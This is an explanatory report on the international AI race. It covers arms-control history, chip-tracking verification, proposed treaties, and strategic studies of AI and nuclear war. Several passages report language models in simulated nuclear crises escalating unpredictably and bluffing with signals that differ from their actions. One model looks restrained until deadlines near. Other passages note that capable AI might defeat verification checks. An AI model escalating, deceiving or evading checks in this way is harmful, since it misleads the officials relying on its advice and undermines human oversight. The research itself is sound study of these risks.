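Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969. His advisers considered such weapons unreliable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Cheap germ weapons would mainly have helped weaker states. Their use also carried a stigma and was banned by a 1925 international agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned making or keeping them but did not provide for inspections.

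The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its own weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted to it in 1992.

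Ken Alibek, another leading scientist in the programme, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, the United States could not prove that it had stopped, so its restraint did little to reassure Soviet scientists. Inspections would have been difficult, because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. Limits on AI training would be hard to check for a similar reason, since a data centre running existing models for customers looks from the outside like one training a more powerful model.

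In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should control all dangerous nuclear work and punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and rejected the plan.

The order of these steps mattered because the United States was ahead. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its research and admit inspectors while its rival still had the only bombs. Chinese leaders could see an American proposal to freeze AI at today's level in much the same way.

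### Asilomar and technologies left undeveloped

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The group feared creating new germs by accident. Researchers appear to have respected the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health later made similar rules a condition of its funding.

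The pause was short, covered only some experiments and affected a small field that depended on public money. Laboratory staff would have been among the first to catch a dangerous germ. The biologists were competing for discoveries, but nobody expected a lead of a few months to bring world domination. The rules also did not stop the Soviet weapons programme, which used the new genetic methods to make its germs deadlier. The AI companies that paused training in 2026 had much more money at stake, and their pauses were shorter.

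In her 2022 essay "Let's think about slowing down AI", Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts lists technologies that people held back from developing or using without a treaty. She points out that countries have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of people, although these might make them more competitive. A Chinese scientist who edited the genes of babies went to prison. She also lists nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that she says kills 500,000 people a year. American regulators blocked human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

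Grace's examples are good evidence against the claim that someone will always build a valuable technology as soon as they can, but weaker evidence that rivals would give up superintelligence. A country that genetically enhanced its children would wait about 20 years for any advantage, and a strep vaccine would not help it defeat a rival. Grace also chose cases of restraint, so her list can't show how common restraint is. Stigma and caution seem to work best when being first brings no great power, but believers in a decisive strategic advantage think being first in AI would bring such power.

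### What inspectors could see

Most proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement start with specialised chips. The most capable AI systems need thousands of them, and inspectors can count chips but can't easily measure what a system can do.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three tasks: watching the chips in declared data centres, keeping track of new chips, and finding hidden ones. They consider the first two technically manageable today. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun part of a declared workload to see whether the result matches, then cut the power if they still had doubts.

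New chips are fairly easy to follow because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them, and three companies make the memory they need. Governments could track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, or stop production as a last resort.

Hidden chips are the main weakness in checking limits on AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by Epoch AI, which linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch AI's survey of large data centres had located only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for.

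Cooling equipment makes a large data centre easy to spot. Joshua Clymer wrote a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its test sample, it found every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need, but missed all the smaller ones.

How much this matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Proposals usually limit the total number of calculations used to train a model. Among the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review, four set a ceiling, and these range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. If each H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful calculations per second, a hidden site would reach the lowest and highest ceilings in these times:

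| H100 chips | What the site looks like | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 317 years |
| 1,000 | Has cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Has cooling towers that are unusual for a building of its size | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Is difficult to conceal | 3 hours | 4 months |

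Governments could therefore enforce a high ceiling partly by looking for big buildings. But a few containers could break a low ceiling, so governments would have to track the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly recommend tracking chips because they think rogue data centres would be difficult to find.

Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how a company might also hide extra chips at a site that inspectors already visit, by putting them in a secret room or moving them around the building during the visit. Inspectors could respond by comparing the building with its plans and searching areas that supposedly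 contain no chips.

Governments could also gather evidence by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and protecting whistleblowers. A defector exposed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only about 15 years after its secret expansion began. A small AI project would also employ far fewer people who might talk than the Soviet programme did.

These estimates come mostly from public information, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal and commercial obstacles and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. No government has tried the whole system, and some of the equipment does not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart list methods that need research well before anyone would use them. They also warn that it may be very hard to design checks that a highly capable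 AI could not defeat. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could instead help monitor an arms control agreement.

### Three proposed agreements

The strictest of three recent proposals comes from the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those that use more than 10²². The ceiling is very low, since DeepSeek used about four times that many calculations to train R1. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed in the table, 16 chips would take about two years to reach the ceiling.

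The ban could last for decades. Scher and colleagues accept that it would end the United States' lead, give up some benefits of AI and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they consider this better than racing. They insist on including every country because they estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country might catch up in a couple of years. In a conference version published in July 2026, they still thought the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

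In *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) makes a much more modest proposal, that the United States promise to pause its most advanced AI development for one month once AI began to speed up technological progress dramatically. A panel of experts would decide when that point had come. During the pause, countries that had also verifiably paused could send delegates to negotiate treaties on AI, new weapons, resources in space and other matters.

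The United States would lose little by pausing for a month if its lead is anywhere near the seven months that Epoch AI estimated in January. But because the proposal is so modest, almost everything depends on what the delegates agree. MacAskill acknowledges that the treaties might have no force if the United States soon became far stronger than everyone else. The panel could also call the convention too late, or in anticipation of a boom that never comes.

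*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, falls between these two. It is a story about what governments ought to do, not a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the plan was meant to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the story, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. They would then gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, and stop for several years when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant people. Researchers would use that time, and those AI systems, to work out how to keep superintelligence under control. Alexander thinks China might agree because it is behind,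 so an enforced tie would improve its position. The tie would avoid the problem that made the Baruch Plan fail, but the United States would have to agree to give up its lead.

| | Scher and colleagues | MacAskill | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Large training runs, unmonitored groups of chips and research towards superintelligence | All leading AI development, for one month | How capable AI may become, with a limit that rises over time |
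| Who checks | A technical body under a council led by the United States and China, plus each country's own intelligence agencies | An expert panel decides when to start, but the plan names no inspectors | American and Chinese auditors in each other's data centres |
| What happens on a breach | Sanctions and visa bans, then action to disrupt the project | A country that keeps going loses its seat at the convention | Each side can destroy the other's newer computing power |

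The last punishment is meant to stop either side from ending up with an advantage. An interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, titled *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, mentions kill switches that each country would hold over its rival's chips. No nuclear treaty gave either superpower such a quick way to disable what the other had built.

Alexander reports an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips through sales records and searches. By Epoch AI's count, the missing 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 chips, fewer than the million that Koopmanschap and Barten think might remain unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret programme using the missing chips would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready.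 He has recommended grants to organisations developing it, so he is not a neutral judge of its prospects.

The deal could also collapse without any secret programme. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* rates this as the greater danger, and the fate of the nuclear treaties supports that view. Alexander also cites the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which the United States left in 2018. He argues from such examples that the two countries should achieve what they want within a decade or two, before the deal falls apart.

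A collapse of the deal could be worse than having no deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the plan holds back software from about 2030 while computing power keeps growing, by about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a runaway improvement in AI about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, a process that would have taken a year could take two weeks. In 2040 it could take less than a day. The plan relies on kill switches to guard against this danger, so they would have to work when the two governments trusted each other least.

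*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the more practical objection that Plan A explains in detail how each government would see and destroy the other's computing power, but gives almost no procedure for making decisions together. The governments would have to agree on when an AI system was safe enough to raise the limit, which inspectors can't determine by counting chips.

### Better algorithms

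The main objection to all limits based on hardware is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. A dangerous system that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take 100 after about four years, and the site needed to train it would shrink from one that satellites can spot to one that fits in a shipping container. Chip makers add to the problem by packing more computing power into each chip, and new methods make it easier to train a model on computers spread across many places.

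A limit on chips, like the missile treaty that didn't limit warheads, could push rivals to compete on whatever it doesn't cover, such as better algorithms. Unlike warheads, algorithms are ideas, so satellites can't photograph them and nobody can take them back once they have spread.

Koopmanschap and Barten reply that the objection applies mostly to the search for hidden chips. If governments have tracked every chip since it left the factory, they can watch a group of 100 as well as a group of 10,000, though it would cost more. This is a good reply for new chips, but it doesn't help with the ones that are already missing, or with ordinary computers and gaming hardware, which their study leaves out.

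The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a ban on research can fail badly when a government wants to break it. But most AI researchers want to publish, change jobs and raise money, and a ban would make all of that harder even if a few continued in secret.

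Plan A instead tries to steer progress towards methods that need a lot of computing power, which would be of little use to a small secret project. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement claimed that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on scale. If that is right, someone with 100 chips could not use most of the new ideas. But the commenter gave no evidence for this figure, and a single advance that works at small scale might be enough to make the limits useless.

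The plan also requires companies to publish their research, which could make that exception available to everyone. Another commenter wanted to make spreading such knowledge a serious crime and to keep Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to stricter limits if governments would support them.

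A third participant pointed out a problem with the secretive version. If the inspectors came across a way to build superintelligence with very few chips, both governments would know it, and each could use it without the other finding out. Verification would no longer be enough to maintain the agreement. Each government would have to fear losing control so much that it refused to build the system even if it suspected its rival was already doing so.

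## Strategic studies and simulated crises on AI and war

Strategists have proposed several ways in which AI, or the race to build it, could start a war between nuclear powers. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) sets out many of the main arguments. It is a collection of essays for RAND and Perry World House whose contributors often disagree.

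### Combat at machine speed

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks that hotlines and diplomatic channels may be too slow to stop a flash war, in which automated forces escalate before humans can step in. In past crises, leaders had at least a little time to talk and work out what the other side intended. He saw no public evidence that governments had done much to prepare for a crisis in which leaders had no time to do this.

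Automated weapons have already made deadly mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries mistook a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 for incoming missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

But a mistake becomes a war only if leaders keep fighting once they know what happened. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, sees strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. In 1988, for example, an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, but the two countries did not go to war. Mueller cites wargames run by Erik Lin-Greenberg in which players responded less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a piloted aircraft. Automation could therefore make some clashes easier to settle.

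History is a weaker guide to conflict between two heavily automated forces, because no such forces have ever fought. Even a few minutes of unplanned attacks could destroy so many ships or satellites that leaders would feel unable to stop fighting.

### Who decides to launch

Launching nuclear weapons is the most dangerous decision to automate. Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of it, and China agreed to the same principle with the United States in 2024. No country is known to let a language model launch nuclear weapons, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon.

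Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule. They cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for retaliating even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. The version that entered service in the 1980s still left the final order to a few officers in a bunker, so launch was not fully automatic. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

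According to War on the Rocks, handing launch authority to AI could cause an accidental launch, but it could also deter an enemy from attacking by making retaliation more certain. A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack might accept that risk.

The pledges also leave room for AI to influence a decision that a human makes. A president who learns of a possible attack may have only minutes to respond. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* suggests that a well-designed AI system could help by comparing the military effects and civilian deaths of different responses, which no staff of advisers could do in time. But the same system could mislead a president who had no time to check it. According to Futurism, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico in 2025 that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon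 had no standing guidance on using AI in nuclear command. A senior official said the administration supported human control.

### Finding hidden missiles

A country can deter a nuclear attack if enough of its weapons would survive to destroy the attacker's cities. This second-strike capability depends largely on hiding missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers. AI that combined data from satellites, sonar and intercepted messages might find them. A country that expected to lose its missiles might then fire them early in a crisis.

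Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to make a disarming attack reliable. The attacker would have to find and destroy nearly everything at about the same time, using thousands of pieces of equipment, without ever having rehearsed the whole operation. A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose a country has 60 hidden launchers and can afford to double them, and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one:

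| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that at least one of 60 survives | Chance that at least one of 120 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 99% | 45% | 70% |
| 99.9% | 6% | 11% |

An attacker who is 99 percent effective against each launcher still faces almost even odds that at least one will survive. Decoys would further help the defender by making each real launcher harder to find. Fearon draws on a 2023 book by Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining so much uncertain data may be impossible for any computer.

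This calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', but a cyberattack on the command system could disable all of them together. Fearon replies that a country can cut that system off from other networks and protect its messages with random codes printed on paper. The loss of communications would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

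Missile defence faces similar obstacles, because the attacker can add decoys or use missiles that change course unpredictably. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that missile defences cannot stop. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, countries could move them into large lakes, such as Superior or Baikal. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's territory, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

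Some of these measures would be dangerous in themselves. A bomb hidden in a foreign city could explode by accident or fall into other hands, and keeping bombers in the air led to the near-disaster over North Carolina in 1961. Fearon accepts that an arms race to restore deterrence could bring new risks. He thinks a cold-blooded first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

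He also concedes that his argument would fail against AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. Rendall and colleagues compare people guessing what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent with gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it also applies to an attacker, whose leader would have to risk whole cities on a plan that nobody could test.

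If Fearon is right, a lead in AI is worth much less to a government than people who talk of world domination suggest. He points to North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with that of the United States but whose nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Economic growth from AI would not change that. However, nuclear weapons do not prevent all conflict. Fearon says they turn a confrontation from a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, into an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war.

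### Not knowing who is stronger

In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. One of his answers was that states can disagree about who would win.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If the first puts its chance of winning at 70 percent and the second puts its own at 60 percent, they expect 60 and 50 from fighting, and no division of 100 gives both that much. If they agreed that the first state had a 55 percent chance, they would expect 45 and 35, which would leave 20 to bargain over.

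AI could make such disagreements more common, because its capabilities are hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its forces. But Fearon argues that if commanders on both sides suspect hackers have compromised their systems, they may be less willing to start a complicated operation.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks uncertainty is more dangerous than AI's power. She compares the period before AGI with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that moving quickly to AGI could be safer than a long transition, provided governments can track one another's progress through test results and the size of training runs.

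Kreps also hopes AGI would help prevent crises. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and where a conflict might spread. She argues that if governments used common methods and formats, their forecasts might be similar enough to make misunderstandings less likely, even if they didn't share one system.

Whether speed reduces the total risk of war depends on how much it raises the yearly risk. If the risk is 2 percent a year for 20 years, the total is 33 percent. Getting through the transition in five years lowers the total risk only if the yearly risk stays below about 8 percent. Kreps expects AGI in 15 to 30 years, so her argument gives less reason to hurry if AGI is already close.

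Brundage expects AI to do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, and he sees the pace itself as a danger. During the Cold War, the superpowers had years to develop ideas about deterrence and habits of communication. They set up a nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, before governments learn to manage it. He therefore wants common safety and security standards, ways to verify that they are met, and incentives to meet them, without ending competition.

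The disagreement is about whether a fast race can also be open, since competition gives rivals reasons to hide their progress. Fearon's essay raises another problem for Kreps. There is no data from wars between states with AGI, so leaders could not easily tell whether a simulation of such a war was accurate. Two governments with similar forecasts might also be wrong in the same way.

### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

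States may also fight because one of them is about to become stronger and cannot credibly promise not to exploit its advantage. Suppose two equally matched states each hold half of something worth 100. One fears that its rival's AI will reduce its chance of winning a war from 50 to 10 percent, which would leave it with a share of about 10. A war now would permanently settle the division, and would be worth 50 to the state that starts it, minus that state's losses from fighting.

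If the war costs 10, attacking makes sense when the state thinks the shift has more than a 25 percent chance of happening. If the war costs 40 or more, attacking never makes sense. Nuclear retaliation would cost far more than that in almost any dispute, unless a government regarded domination by its rival as nearly as bad as nuclear war.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios and judge a preventive war to be unlikely. They find it more likely when a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to stop a rival from gaining one, even though the state without AGI has more to fear. A state with a monopoly could be nearly certain that others would catch up, whereas a state trying to stop a rival would have to guess whether the rival was going to develop AGI. The monopolist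 might also believe that its AI would reduce its losses in an attack.

The historical evidence for the finding is mixed. While the United States had a nuclear monopoly, some Americans urged a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but President Truman did not start one. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both have them.

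If a government expected AGI to bring total dominance, the shift in power in the example would look larger and more certain. The newsletter Import AI describes an uncomfortable choice for government advisers. Telling leaders how powerful AI might become could help them prepare, but it could also make an attack more tempting.

A preventive attack can fall short of open war. Mueller lists chip factories, data centres, power lines and researchers among the possible targets, and hacking, sabotage and assassination among the methods. Threats of retaliation are less convincing when the victim might be unable to prove who was responsible. Extra protection is expensive and can slow the work, while an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Small attacks are therefore more plausible than a missile strike on a data centre, but a victim could respond with a larger attack.

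Mueller also suggests that China might not attack at all, because its leaders could let American companies solve the hardest problems first, steal or copy the results, and concentrate on using AI well. Destroying the laboratories would then remove a useful source of ideas.

Enforcing an agreement could create some of the same danger. Brundage would allow the threat of military action in extreme cases, such as when a country lets AI do high-risk research without human oversight. He thinks this differs from a preventive attack because the target would have broken clear rules. The distinction is reasonable if the target has accepted those rules, but a country that never signed the agreement would probably see little difference.

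### Taiwan's chip plants

China claims Taiwan, where TSMC has its most advanced chip plants. Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war. If AI determined which country would dominate, control of the plants would be worth more to both sides. American export controls may add to the danger, because China would lose less if the plants were destroyed when it already cannot buy their best chips.

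China would gain little by capturing Taiwan's chip plants, because they depend on foreign machines, parts and engineers. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced machines if China invaded. China could still gain by depriving the United States of chips, but its own companies would suffer from the war and the sanctions that followed. TSMC has started to make advanced chips in Arizona, which slowly reduces the stakes in Taiwan. China's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI race, so AI is more likely to affect the timing of a war over the island than to be its only cause.

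AI could also change how such a war would go. Fearon thinks that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an invasion. Overall, though, he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to expose themselves when they move. Mueller adds that either side might attack the other's AI industry in a war that began over something else.

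The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times for a 2023 report. The island stayed independent of Beijing in most games, but the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Those games left out nuclear weapons. In a later series that included them, the pressure to use them was greatest when the Chinese players faced a defeat that threatened Communist Party rule. This matches Fearon's idea of an auction, because the side that is losing with conventional weapons can still raise the risk.

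### Language models in charge of a crisis

Researchers have also had language models play national leaders in simulated crises. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published the best-known early study in 2024. Eight copies of the same model each ran an invented country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, running each ten times in each of three scenarios: a peaceful start, an invasion and a cyberattack. They scored actions for escalation, with peaceful moves at −2, violent attacks at 28 and nuclear attacks at 60.

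All five models escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms against one another. GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 even from a peaceful start. Nuclear attacks were rare. The most erratic model was a raw version of GPT-4, which had not been trained to be helpful and safe. Its justification for one nuclear strike was "We have it! Let's use it." This result is a warning about using raw models, but it is weak evidence about products that have had safety training. All five models are now several generations old.

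Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts played in teams. OpenAI models of the time made decisions for a whole team, either directly or after simulating its discussion. The models agreed with the experts on many choices but could be more aggressive, and their answers depended on the model and the task setup. The simulated discussions were shallow and had far too little disagreement.

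Lamparth and colleagues also told the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths", and this made no significant difference. By contrast, Pham and colleagues found in their race game that a description of a company's executive could greatly change a model's behaviour. Perhaps describing a single person in charge affects the models more than describing the members of a team. Whatever the reason, a model's response to a personality in one game does not show how it would respond in another.

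Newer models play more skillfully, but not necessarily with more restraint. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes carried out a more severe action than the one the model chose.

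In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Full-scale nuclear attacks on the enemy's country were rare. No model surrendered or made a major concession, even when it was losing, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-threats more often than to compliance. The models also bluffed and reasoned at length about what their rivals believed.

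GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every game without a deadline, but it won three-quarters of the games with one because it escalated sharply as time ran out. Testing it only without deadlines would have made it look much safer than it was.

These games were far more violent than similar games with human players. The political scientist Reid Pauly found in archival records that American officials and officers who played crisis games between 1958 and 1972 were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The comparison is rough, because Payne did not test people on the same scenarios. The rules may also have encouraged escalation, since a model that gave up territory was more likely to lose. Each pair of models played only six games, so the differences between models are uncertain. Stronger models have since replaced all three.

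Other researchers use many short questions instead of a few long games. A CSIS team led by Benjamin Jensen tested seven models on 400 foreign policy scenarios in 2025 and found that some recommended escalation much more readily than others. The models also tended to recommend more force when advising the United States or Britain than when advising China or Russia. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such testing to the spread of nuclear weapons and to arms control. This is useful because advice given long before a crisis can affect whether one happens.

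These tests can show how much a model's advice changes with its training, the wording of the task or a deadline. An armed force would need to know this before it relied on a model, and the results so far suggest that a model can seem restrained in one setting and reckless in another. The tests cannot give the probability of a war, because the models were given only a few pages of text, with no real lives at stake, and may have responded as if the task were fiction or a game to win.

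The models could affect a real crisis through their advice, even without the power to give orders. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then let them change their answers after receiving advice. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to trust it too much, while those with the most knowledge were better at judging when to rely on it. Senior officials often know only a little about AI. AI systems can also argue for their advice, and Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026 that these systems were more persuasive than champion debaters.

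An AI adviser that favours escalation could be dangerous even if people don't always accept its arguments. It could leave out a peaceful option, or describe an ambiguous radar signal as a probable attack. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov had to doubt a simple computer warning, but an officer today might have to doubt a system that gives plausible reasons and answers objections.

### How many people a war could kill

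A war over AI could be catastrophic without threatening human survival. A conventional war over Taiwan might kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people. A nuclear war would be far worse, mainly because smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine could kill more than five billion people after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and more than two billion after one between India and Pakistan.

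These estimates are disputed. They depend on how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the air for years, and a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory calculated in 2018 that a regional nuclear war would send much less soot that high than earlier studies had assumed. China also had only about 600 warheads in 2025, far fewer than Russia.

Even under the worst of these estimates, billions of people would survive. Some countries, such as Australia and New Zealand, could probably still grow enough food for their own populations. For a war to cause extinction, something would have to kill the survivors, such as an engineered disease that reached every refuge. Fearon thinks states have reasons not to release such a disease, which could infect their own people, and he worries more about AI helping terrorists make one.

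War could also increase the danger of losing control of AI. A government that feared defeat would be under great pressure to use its most capable systems before anyone had tested them properly, and to give them access to weapons and factories. The risk of extinction would then come from the AI, and people would have taken that risk because of the war.

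## Arguments that a lead or mutual threats would keep the race safe

Some people who take the dangers of advanced AI seriously still think a race could end well. One camp wants the United States to get far enough ahead that it can take the time to be careful. Another expects the great powers to hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might let its owner dominate the rest.

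### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for an American lead in "Situational Awareness", a book-length essay of June 2024. He expected AGI as soon as 2027, and superintelligence soon after that. Kannegieter (2024), writing in Lawfare, thought the AGI forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. But the argument for a lead doesn't depend on the date, because it concerns the months when AI is improving fastest, which Aschenbrenner expected to be very volatile. He argued that a country with a rival close behind could not slow down during those months, but one with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it and put extra work into alignment.

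He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, and that a lead of one or two months would leave much less. He also thought researchers could solve alignment in months. A year's lead might be plenty if he was right, but no lead that anyone expects would be enough if alignment takes a decade.

On this view, losing would also be a disaster in itself, because a dictatorship with a superintelligence could watch and manipulate people so thoroughly that nobody could ever overthrow it. In October 2024 Dario Amodei called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which he hoped would lead to an "eternal 1991" (the year the Soviet Union collapsed). Rendall and colleagues quote similar statements from 2026. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in August about the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical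 rivals", and Trump said in September that the United States was leading China and would continue to.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects rapid AI development but describes two more arguments for it. The first is that slowing AI down might also slow alignment research, because safety researchers need capable systems to study and may soon be able to delegate much of their work to such systems. The second is that if AI is going to cure diseases, more people will die of those diseases with each year of delay.

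### How a lead could disappear

Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They then ask how the United States could build it without provoking a war, and see only three ways:

- China might not have noticed what superintelligence would mean. But then the United States has nobody to race.
- The United States might hide its project. But a project of that size needs huge amounts of power, equipment and staff, which would be hard to conceal.
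- China might hold back from attacking because it expects to win. But it would expect this only in a close race, in which the United States has no lead to spend on safety.

The argument that China would attack to stop an American lead is somewhat too simple. China might be far behind without knowing it, or might know it and still not dare to attack a nuclear power. Burdette and Demelash judged a preventive war unlikely, and if they are right, an American lead could survive.

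A lead would still have to survive theft, which helped end the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which AI companies reach about level two or three. On that scale, only level five would stop an all-out effort by a major state. They doubt that a few months of quick fixes would get a company to level four. Katzke and Futerman add that extreme security could put off talented researchers, and that gathering the work in one place would give an enemy a single target.

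The seven-month lead that Epoch AI estimated is also national, so no single company can use it on its own. If one pauses, another can announce a new model, as Google did in September. A government that wanted to use the lead would have to slow all its companies at once, and the White House Accord gives nobody the power to do that.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would work even after an American victory. The United States would have to intimidate China into accepting its safety rules, or disarm China and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. It would also have to want to use its advantage to improve safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment, although its AI Action Plan included research on controlling AI systems.

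Winning the race could also undermine democracy in the winning country. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to overpower foreign armies could also overpower domestic opponents, which would make a coup much easier for the few people in charge of it. People want soldiers to refuse illegal orders, and a superintelligence would need a similar safeguard. Engineers working in secret and in a hurry seem unlikely to build that safeguard correctly, and voters would have no chance to check it.

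### What hurrying costs

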